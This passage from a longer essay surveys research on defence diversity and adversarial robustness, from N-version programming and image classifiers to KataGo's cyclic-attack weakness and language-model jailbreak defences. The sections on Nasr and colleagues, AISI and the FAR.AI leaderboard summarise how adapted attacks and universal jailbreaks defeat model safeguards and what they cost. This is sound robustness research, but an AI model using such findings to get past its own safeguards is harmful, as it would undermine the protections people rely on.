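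These methods resemble hiring separate teams. The models will differ, but nothing ensures that they differ on the inputs where they fail. If the collection contains no example of a certain fraud, none of the random samples drawn from it will either.

Other methods reward disagreement during training. Suppose each model gives a numerical score *f*ᵢ, the correct score is *y*, and the ensemble uses the average score *f̄*. Then

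$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \text{average of } (f_i - y)^2 \;-\; \text{average of } (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. If the correct score is 10 and two models give 8 and 12, each is wrong by 2 but their average is exactly right. If both give 12, the average is also wrong by 2. Negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in 1999, applies this by rewarding each model for differing from the ensemble's average as well as for being accurate.

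Some researchers more directly penalize ensemble members for being vulnerable to the same attacks. For each member, they calculate the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. If two members have nearly the same direction, one change may fool both, so the researchers add a penalty that grows as the directions align. DVERGE, a method from 2020, instead finds inputs that exploit one member's weaknesses and trains the other members to classify them correctly.

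Such training is a form of forced diversity and comes closer to what Littlewood and Miller's model requires. But like adversarial training, it covers only the changes that the designers allow and the search finds, so the members may still share a weakness to other changes.

Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee different weaknesses either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to AI models that write software and other models that check it. Models can share training data, an ancestor model, training procedures, and the tools and instructions they run with. A second vendor may use a different training procedure, but both vendors' models often learn from the same public text and code.

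Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence with a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws}}{\text{checker's miss rate on flaws planted independently}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the checker and the builder fail independently. If a checker misses 10% of planted flaws but 40% of the builder's own, the ratio is 4, and a test that used only planted flaws would understate its miss rate on the builder's own flaws by a factor of four. Ghanem expects conventional analysis programs and mathematical proofs to be less correlated with a trained builder, because they don't learn from the same data, but only for the kinds of flaw they cover. Ghanem acknowledges it is still a hypothesis that models writing, defending and attacking software all fail together.

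### Ways of combining defences

An ensemble's safety also depends on the rule that combines its outputs into one decision. The table shows different rules applied to the mail filters. In the rows with different methods, 10% of frauds are hard for each of three filters, and no fraud is hard for more than one. The last column shows how often a fraud gets through if the sender uses only hard ones.

| Arrangement | Missed, ordinary mix | Missed, hard frauds only |
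|---|---|---|
| One filter, or three exact copies | 10% | 91% |
| Three built separately by one method, any can block | 7.5% | 75% |
| Three built separately by one method, majority decides | 9.8% | 98% |
| Three different methods, any can block | 0.003% | 0.009% |
| Three different methods, majority decides | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Three different methods, one chosen at random each time | 10% | 31% |

Voting limits false alarms. If each of three filters wrongly flags 2% of honest messages and these errors are independent, the company loses 5.9% of honest mail when any filter can block, but only 0.12% when two must agree. But when most filters miss a fraud, they outvote the one that catches it. Against such frauds, three voters do worse than one, and Eckhardt and Lee show that adding more voters makes this worse. Littlewood and colleagues note that some sets of three different methods make a two-out-of-three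 system less reliable than three identical copies would. According to Littlewood and Strigini, voting is comparatively rare in computer security.

Layered checks examine an input one after another, and any of them can stop it. Each layer receives only what the earlier ones let through, so its average performance across all inputs is a poor guide to how much it adds. In the example, a second filter built by the same method misses 10% of all frauds but 83% of those the first filter lets through, so 8.3% of frauds go undetected. A cruder check that misses 30% of all frauds, but only 5% of those the first filter lets through, would leave 0.5% undetected. Littlewood and Strigini call it "tailored diversity" when each layer is chosen to catch what the others are most likely to miss. The telephone call before a large payment could be such a layer.

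Randomization means choosing the defence by chance each time, so that an attacker can't prepare for a particular one, just as a player can't prepare for an unpredictable mix of moves in rock-paper-scissors. It takes little computation because only one filter examines each message, but an attack then has to beat only that filter. In the table, a hard fraud gets through 31% of the time, and a sender who can make five attempts succeeds at least once about 84% of the time.

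A program can also add small random changes to its input, which can make even exact copies useful because some faults appear only under very specific conditions. Littlewood and colleagues describe fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of software failures. They also cite an experiment in which programs that had failed on an input tried again with a slightly different one. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Random changes therefore help mainly with faults that only a narrow range of inputs triggers.

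Diversity across a population limits how many users one attack can reach. Suppose 100 companies use the same filter, which has a 10% chance each year of meeting an attack that defeats it completely. If they instead split equally among four filters with the same risk, and the filters fail independently, each company still has a 10% chance of being affected, and an average of ten are still affected each year. But the chance that all 100 are affected in the same year falls from 10% to 0.01%, while the chance that at least some are affected rises from 10% to 34%.

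In 1970, southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop, which was vulnerable because it was so uniform. To produce hybrid seed, growers have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves, and they used to do this by removing the tassels by hand. Seed companies avoided this work by breeding from plants that produced no fertile pollen because of a gene in their cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. By 1970, about 85% of American corn had this "Texas cytoplasm". The same gene also made the plants sensitive to a toxin from a new strain of the blight fungus. Farmers were growing many hybrids with different genes in the nucleus, so the crop looked more diverse than it was. The epidemic ended after seed companies went back to other types of cytoplasm.

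Only some of these arrangements change the filters' blind spots. Copies of a filter all have the same ones, separate teams may produce different ones by chance, and different methods and tailored layers change them deliberately. Voting, random choice and a mixed population leave each filter's blind spots unchanged and affect only how many filters an attack must beat or how many users it harms.

### Redundancy and degeneracy in biology

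Biologists make a similar distinction between redundancy, which means having identical spares, and degeneracy, which means having structurally different parts that can perform the same function. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares a redundant system to a boat with two engines and a degenerate one to a boat with sails and oars. Bad fuel can stop both engines, but the crew can still row when there is no wind.

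*A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* attributes the term to Edelman and Gally (2001) and gives the example of cells, which can make the energy-carrying molecule ATP by two chemical routes. One needs no oxygen, so cells can still make some ATP when oxygen is short. Identical spares help with a narrower range of problems. *Degeneracy* gives the examples of replacing a failed part and producing more when demand rises.

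Degenerate parts usually overlap in only some of their functions, which also lets a part with spare capacity relieve one whose work it can't do. Imagine four fraud investigators. Two can handle invoices and payroll, and the other two can handle expenses and refunds. If invoice fraud surges while refund fraud falls, the second pair has spare time but can't help the first. Now suppose one investigator handles invoices and payroll, the next payroll and expenses, the third expenses and refunds, and the fourth refunds and invoices. Anyone with spare time can now help with the invoices, either by working on them directly or by taking other work from a colleague who can.

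Whitacre and Bender (2009) tested this idea in *Networked buffering*, using a simulation of genes and proteins. Each protein could do two jobs. In the redundant systems, any two proteins shared both jobs or neither, while in the degenerate systems they shared at most one. Both kinds of system had the same total abilities, but the degenerate ones coped better when the environment changed, and their advantage grew with the size of the change. They could also survive more combinations of disabled genes.

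Whitacre and Bender then let only the proteins that shared a job with the disabled ones respond. The degenerate systems lost their whole advantage, so it had come from chains of reassignment like the one among the investigators. Such reassignment partly solves the problem of specialization under a fixed capacity, because flexible parts can move to an unfamiliar threat and the system doesn't need a separate reserve for each threat.

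The simulation measured how systems cope with lost parts and changing demands. It did not include an attacker looking for a weakness that all the parts share, and parts with different structures can still share one. For example, a boat with sails and oars has two ways to move, but neither helps if a hole in the hull sinks the boat.

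## Does resistance to past attacks carry over to new ones?

A defender who repairs a system after every attack needs the repairs to help against attacks that nobody has tried yet. If adaptation makes systems fragile, the repairs will help little and may do harm. If red-teaming works as its supporters expect, training on more varied attacks should make systems resist a wider range of new ones. Researchers have tested these predictions on image classifiers, Go-playing programs and language models. In each case they took a defence against known attacks and tested it on something it did not cover.

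How good the results look depends on the comparison. Suppose the retrained mail filter stops 99% of last year's frauds but only 40% of a new kind. The gap between 99% and 40% shows how incompletely the resistance carried over. To find out whether retraining helped at all against the new kind, the company has to compare 40% with the share the filter stopped before retraining. If that was only 10%, then 40% is good progress.

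### Image classifiers

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained image classifiers against particular kinds of change and then attacked them with six other kinds, including warping the picture and covering it with artificial fog or snow. A program adjusted the warping, fog or snow to fool each classifier.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues scored each classifier against the best that training had achieved for that attack:

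$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{classifier's accuracy under the attack}}{\text{best accuracy reached by training on that same attack}}$$

They added up both accuracies over six strengths of attack before dividing. A score of 100 means that a classifier does as well as classifiers trained specifically against the attack. The table shows what happened when the training attack could alter every pixel by up to a fixed limit, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255:

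| Limit per pixel in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Score on the training attack | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training, with a limit of 4, tripled the score on unforeseen attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than three percentage points. Raising the limit to 16 improved the score on the training attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A team that tested only against the training attack would therefore have chosen the classifier that was worse against unforeseen attacks.

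The results fit the pattern specialization predicts, but only between moderate and heavy adversarial training. Even the most heavily trained classifier scored more than twice as high on unforeseen attacks as one with no adversarial training.

The choice of training attack also mattered. When Kang and colleagues limited the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel, the score on unforeseen attacks rose to 50.7 and then levelled off. Training on both kinds of change took twice as much computing power and reached only 50.9. But the two kinds are closely related, so this result is weak evidence of what more varied training would do.

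In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained single networks against several types of change at once. None of these networks resisted every type as well as a network trained against that type alone. They also proved that in a simple statistical model, increasing resistance to one type of change must reduce resistance to another. Real pictures may not follow that model, but their experiments showed a similar trade-off.

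Adversarial training can even make a classifier less accurate on some kinds of altered images. Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that it lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. It also lowered accuracy on pictures with altered contrast or with noise that varies slowly across the image. The training helped against changes that vary quickly from one pixel to the next, but it made slowly varying changes more damaging. In Kang and colleagues' tests, too, fog was the only attack against which training with a limit on the total size of the change brought no substantial improvement.

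The repair made the classifier worse on foggy pictures. A team that tested only fine-grained attacks would miss this failure, but it is easy to find by testing the classifier on foggy pictures.

Some methods help a little against most of the unforeseen attacks. One is AugMix, which trains a classifier on random mixtures of simple alterations and uses no attacks. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, it raised the average score on the six unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, with gains on five and no change on the sixth. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered pictures. AugMix gave far less protection than adversarial training, but it had no comparable drawback.

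### Must resistance reduce accuracy?

In the table above, accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from 86.7% to 70.8% as adversarial training becomes more demanding. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. If it is, people who design classifiers face a choice similar to the forester's between trees and firebreaks.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the conflict between the two can be built into the task. Their example has one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1, and the strong clue matches it 95% of the time. Each of the 10,000 weak clues is a number that averages 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1, with random variation of about 1 either way. One weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.01, so its sign gives the correct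 label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on the weak clues then gets nearly everything wrong. The shift is too small to change the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this choice. If *p* is the reliability of the strong clue and a classifier's error rate without an attack is at most δ, then

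$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under one.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied that real pictures are not like this. In the standard datasets they examined, pictures with different labels were much further apart than the attacks could move them. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, any two pictures with different labels differed by at least 0.2 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack can change each pixel by only 0.03. In principle, a classifier could therefore label all of those pictures correctly and keep the same labels under any attack of that size. Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods.

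Both results can be correct, because Tsipras and colleagues showed that some tasks force a conflict, while Yang and colleagues showed that these picture collections don't have to. Still, a classifier that is perfect on one of these collections may be very hard to find by training, and it may do badly on pictures outside it.

Later progress partly supports Yang and colleagues. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was 87.3% accurate on unaltered pictures and about 46% accurate under their strongest attack. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 94% and 74%, using much larger networks and many artificially generated pictures. Accuracy and resistance rose together, so much of the earlier loss was avoidable.

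Bartoldson and colleagues expected accuracy under attack to level off at about 90% with further scaling. They estimated that people would do no better, partly because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. All these figures are for the kind of attack the networks were trained on. The tests on unforeseen attacks show why better resistance to that kind can't be assumed to carry over to others.

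### A Go program and nine rounds of repair

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. The dispute about accuracy doesn't arise in Go, because a move that holds up against the best reply is a better move. The game also has fixed rules and a clear winner.

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the attacker won 97% of its games. The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it had found a position that KataGo misjudges. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures it. People can learn to use this "cyclic" attack, and a novice can easily learn to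 defend against it.

KataGo searches before choosing each move, and a longer search makes it stronger. At 64 search steps per move, it already plays better than any human. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo using 4,096 steps per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first, which was to start a small share of the program's training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from hand-made positions that contained the cyclic attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which the program learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved program. In these rounds, 18% of the program's training games were against the attacker. The third was to train a new program with a different neural network design, the vision transformer, in case the old design had caused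 the weakness.

The defences worked well against the original attack. The program trained on hand-made positions never lost to the original attacker, and the program from the nine rounds could beat every earlier attacker. The new network design lost only 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, even with a fairly short search. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program:

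| Program under attack | Newly trained attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Variant of the cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Variant of the cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker that had not taken part in the rounds | 512 | 81% |
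| Nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| New network design | Variant of the cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks are versions of the one the programs had trained against, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. The differences are slight to a human player, and the correct defence is no harder. The exception is the new kind of attack in the first row, which leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and then lose a group it had evaluated as captured.

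The attackers also took less computing power to train than the programs they beat. The one that used the new kind of attack took 6% as much as KataGo's own training. The outside attacker in the nine-round test took less than 5%, and the attacker from the final round took 26%.

This experiment matches the robust-yet-fragile argument most closely. A strong system went through repeated attack and repair until its record against known attacks was excellent, and researchers then trained new attackers and measured the effort this took. Testing the program from the nine rounds only against its past opponents would have given almost no sign that it could still lose most of its games. The outside attacker's 4% win rate at 4,096 search steps would also have been misleading, because the attacker from the final round won 42% of its games when the program searched 16 times as many steps.

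The experiment is weaker evidence that more training would fail. Its nine rounds produced only nine attackers, most with similar strategies, so the program faced little variety. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. If the search took less computing power, the program could train against many more attacks, which Tseng and colleagues think might make it fully robust. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, as AlphaStar did, since playing only against itself may be why KataGo doesn't learn about rings.

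A person who has seen one attack that uses a ring of stones generally understands the next one. KataGo generalized less easily, although it had seen far more examples and plays Go far better than people do. Great skill at a task therefore doesn't ensure that a defense against one attack will also fix the general weakness behind it.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. Some are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful material, and others to stop hidden instructions in documents from taking over a model. In their developers' reported tests, most had stopped almost all attacks, but those tests used fixed collections of old attacks, or automated attacks run with little computing power and without knowledge of the defence.

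Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power:

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | From 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector that screens text | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | 2 | 95% for one when the attacker knew its design, and success in every case for the other |

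Two of the defences that add instructions let through as little as 1% of a fixed, standard set of attacks, and one of the trained defences reportedly let through 2%. But adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three.

People did even better than Nasr and colleagues' automated search. More than 500 took part in a competition to defeat some of the defences. In a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the people because there were hundreds of them, but a real system may also face hundreds of attackers.

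These results show that success against old attacks is a poor guide to success against new ones, but not that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could get through, and chose not to measure how much harder each defence made this. They note that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Most of the defences were also research proposals tested separately, whereas large AI companies usually combine several.

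Training on a fixed set of attacks also differs from Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues describe theirs as the only kind that has produced meaningful resistance, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied adversarial training in language models of very different sizes.

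### Whether larger models help

Howe and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, worked mainly with text classifiers, such as spam filters. The models came from two families and ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Size alone did not reliably protect them. On film reviews, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one model was easier to attack than another, despite having over 50 times as many parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the computing power needed to break a model, likewise finds that the benefit of size varies with the type of attack.

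Adversarial training made a much clearer difference. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved on these tasks.

How well this resistance carried over depended on how much the new attack differed from the old one:

- Training on a strong attack gave models of every size good protection against a weaker attack that worked differently.
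- When the attack text moved to a slightly different place in the message, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
- When it moved to a completely different place, no model was reliably protected.

Larger models may therefore learn a more general defence, but it still has limits, and the evidence on size is less settled than it looks. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early account of this research, reported that training on a weak attack helped against a stronger one only if the model was large enough. After more experiments, Howe and colleagues found that smaller models gained more from such training.

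They also compared the costs of attack and defence. Suppose a defender spends an amount *D* of computing power on adversarial training, and an attacker needs an amount *A* to succeed 2% of the time. In their results, roughly,

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

With *s* below 1, doubling the defender's spending less than doubles the attacker's cost. If *s* were 0.5, spending 100 times as much on defence would make an attack only ten times as expensive. The defender's position was worse against new kinds of attack.

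For a given amount of adversarial training, however, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. But this is an extrapolation from models much smaller than today's leading ones, and most of the tasks had only two possible answers.

### How much effort a safeguard now takes to defeat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards of leading commercial models, often in cooperation with the companies. It looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's protection against biological misuse and over 7 hours to defeat the later one's.

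That is about 40 times as much effort, but part of the difference comes from the kind of attack. The expert attacking the earlier model used a flaw that was already public, while the expert attacking the later one had to devise a new attack. The comparison shows that the later model was harder to break with known attacks, but not how long a new attack on the earlier model would have taken. It also covers only two models, and AISI chose the kind of misuse that companies guard against most heavily.

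A model that resists one kind of attack can be much weaker against others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The company had evidently concentrated its defences on one threat, much as the forester does with firebreaks. However, nothing suggests that protecting against biological misuse weakened the model's defences against other requests, and the company may simply have left those unchanged.

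In AISI's data, a model's capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI attributes the improvement in resistance mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing safeguards. This is encouraging because companies can choose to make that effort, but it also means that more capable models will not automatically have better safeguards.

AISI has continued to find ways around models' safeguards. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, according to The Decoder, took six hours to develop an attack that worked on every harmful request in the cybersecurity test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that companies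 usually try to fix the problems it reports to them.

Experts needed six hours in 2026, compared with seven in the earlier test. The tests covered different kinds of misuse, so these figures can't establish that progress has stopped, but they don't show a continuing rise either. Expert hours are also an unstable measure because the experts gain experience and better tools between tests.

FAR.AI measured the cost in money. For the ranking announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity:

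| Model | Universal attacks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The two models that held are clearly much better protected against attacks of this kind. FAR.AI generated 1,000 of the attacks at random. If those were independent, finding no successes among them would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such random combinations work. But this figure covers only combinations of published techniques. A model that resists all of them may still fail against an attack designed for it, as did the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and says that meeting it does not make a model secure.

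### Old attacks, new attacks and the effects of repair

Strong evidence from all three fields shows that resistance to past attacks has increased. This resistance extends beyond exact repeats of those attacks, since moderate adversarial training also helped image classifiers against unfamiliar changes and text classifiers against weaker or slightly altered attacks. The protection shrank as attacks became less familiar, and it was smallest against attackers who adapted to the finished defence.

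It is less certain that new attacks now take more effort. In Go they do, at least when the program searches deeply. The outside attacker's win rate stalled at 4% in training when the program used 4,096 search steps, whereas the original attacker had reached 97% against the unrepaired program. Among language models, the best-protected commercial systems now withstand low-effort methods that defeat others, and some take an expert hours to break. However, much of that evidence comes from known attacks, and hardly any comes from testing one model through successive repairs. An attacker can also avoid the extra effort by choosing a less protected model or a less protected kind of request.

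There is even less evidence that repairs made new attacks easier. The clearest case of harm is the foggy pictures, on which accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. They were not attacks, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could presumably use it. But against Kang and colleagues' six unforeseen attacks, adversarial training raised the average score at every strength they tried.

The evidence from Go points mostly to flaws that were present from the start, as filtering predicts. The attacker from the final round could beat every round's version of the program, even when those versions searched deeply, so its attack did not depend on a flaw that the last repairs had introduced.

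However, when the repaired program searched only 256 steps per move, the outside attacker needed less training to beat it than the original attacker had needed to beat the original program. Nine rounds of repair may have made the program easier to exploit when it searches briefly. The difference could also be chance, since there was only one training run against each program, and the repaired program was much harder to beat when it searched further.

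Nasr and colleagues observed something similar in defences that give a language model extra instructions. Much the same kinds of attack succeeded with the defence as without it, so these defences seem to have left old weaknesses in place without adding new ones. Whether the other kinds of defence created new weaknesses is unknown.

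## Do different defences fail on the same inputs?

New attacks get past most single defences, so a defender might combine several in the hope that an attack that beats one will fail against the next. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that whenever some inputs are harder than others, separately built programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The formula doesn't determine how much more often, so researchers have measured this on software with ordinary inputs, and on image classifiers and language models under attack.

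### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known measurement comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar signals and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

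The versions were very reliable. Six of them never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If version *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* and all versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is approximately

$$\sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j$$

The published failure rates give the predictions in this table:

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs predicted by independence | Inputs observed |
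|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

The first gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Some pairs overlapped completely. For example, version 20, from California, failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, from Virginia, failed. By contrast, version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any program from Virginia.

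The overlap in failures was hard to predict by reading the programs. Four programmers made the same mistake about comparing angles, yet that mistake made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson add in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but affected the same inputs for different reasons. Comparing the designs of two defences may therefore mislead, so one has to count how often they fail on the same inputs.

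Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students had rejected their result. These critics argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams produced 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, and that nobody had tested whether that experiment's programs failed independently. Their strongest evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, whose data also contradicted the assumption of independence. It used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part in the analysis.

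The critics' complaint about realism is partly justified, since the programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk) still describes the correlation between faults as debatable. But no comparable experiment supports the claim that separate development is enough to make failures independent.

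Extra versions still reduced failures, even though the versions did not fail independently. According to the reply, the average single version failed on 0.07% of inputs, while majority votes of three versions failed on 0.004%, about a seventeenth as many. With independent failures, the figure would have been roughly 0.0001%. Some of the improvement probably came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for half of all the failures. In the NASA experiment, combining three versions cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

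These gains apply to random inputs, but an attacker would look for inputs that make many versions fail. Two of the million inputs each made eight of the 27 versions fail. If a designer picks three versions at random, each of those two inputs has a 20% chance of making at least two of them fail, about 5,000 times the chance for a random input.

Ordinary testing may also act as a filter that leaves shared faults in place. About half the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may most easily catch the faults found in only one. They cite a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

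Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 100,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about one input in 10 billion. Even if the true rate of joint failure were 1,000 times higher, a test of a million inputs would probably find none.

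### Ensembles of image classifiers under attack

Early ensemble defences for image classifiers often did well against attackers who knew nothing about them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested three combinations with attacks adapted to the whole ensemble:

- The first compares a classifier's answers on the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. It raises an alarm if the answers differ too much.
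- The second combines a general classifier with specialists that each know only some of the labels.
- The third runs three separately invented detectors and raises an alarm if any of them does.

He and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to change a picture to get past each defence. A higher number means a larger change, but the numbers are comparable only within a row:

| Combination | Pictures | No defence | Best part alone | Whole combination |
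|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Altered copies | Colour photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Colour photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The combinations made attacks harder. Fooling the specialists required changes 81% larger than fooling an ordinary classifier did, and fooling the three detectors required changes 60% larger. But the altered pictures still looked normal to people. In the second row, the whole combination appears weaker than one of its parts. An attack on the combination has to get past that part too, so the search against the part alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

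He and colleagues also made attacks against one of the three detectors at a time and tried them on the other two. This is a test of transfer, the success of an attack made for one model against another:

| Attack made for | Fooled Gong's detector | Fooled Metzen's detector | Fooled Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
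| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Low transfer between detectors doesn't mean that they share few failures. In the bottom row, attacks on Feinman's detector usually failed against the others, but they weren't designed to fool the others. When He and colleagues targeted all three detectors together, they found changes that passed every one and were only slightly larger than those needed to fool the strongest detector alone.

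By 2020 most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, though often weak ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 defences published at leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Three of the defences were ensembles. One gave each label a code and had its members predict parts of it, one trained its members to disagree, and one combined networks that store numbers with different precision.

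The original tests had different faults. The new attack on the ensemble based on codes had to cover the full defence and concentrate on the parts that mattered. The attack on the ensemble trained to disagree needed a better-chosen search, and the attack on the mixed-precision ensemble needed both a better search and more focus on the important parts. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attacks used in training were too weak.

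There was the same disagreement about ensembles whose members see differently transformed copies of a picture. *ATHENA* (2020) argued that weak defences of this type could compensate for one another's failures if they were numerous and varied enough. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested such ensembles with adaptive attacks and found the ensembles less robust than expected.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

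In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) developed a more sophisticated version of the idea by building an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. Extra classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions.

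Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack that makes a network label a dog as a car leaves the intermediate layers still responding mostly as they would to a dog. If so, those layers could outvote the final one. CrossMax is meant to stop one very confident member from deciding the result. Suppose three members give these scores, and an attacker has fooled the third:

| Member | Cat | Dog |
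|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 |
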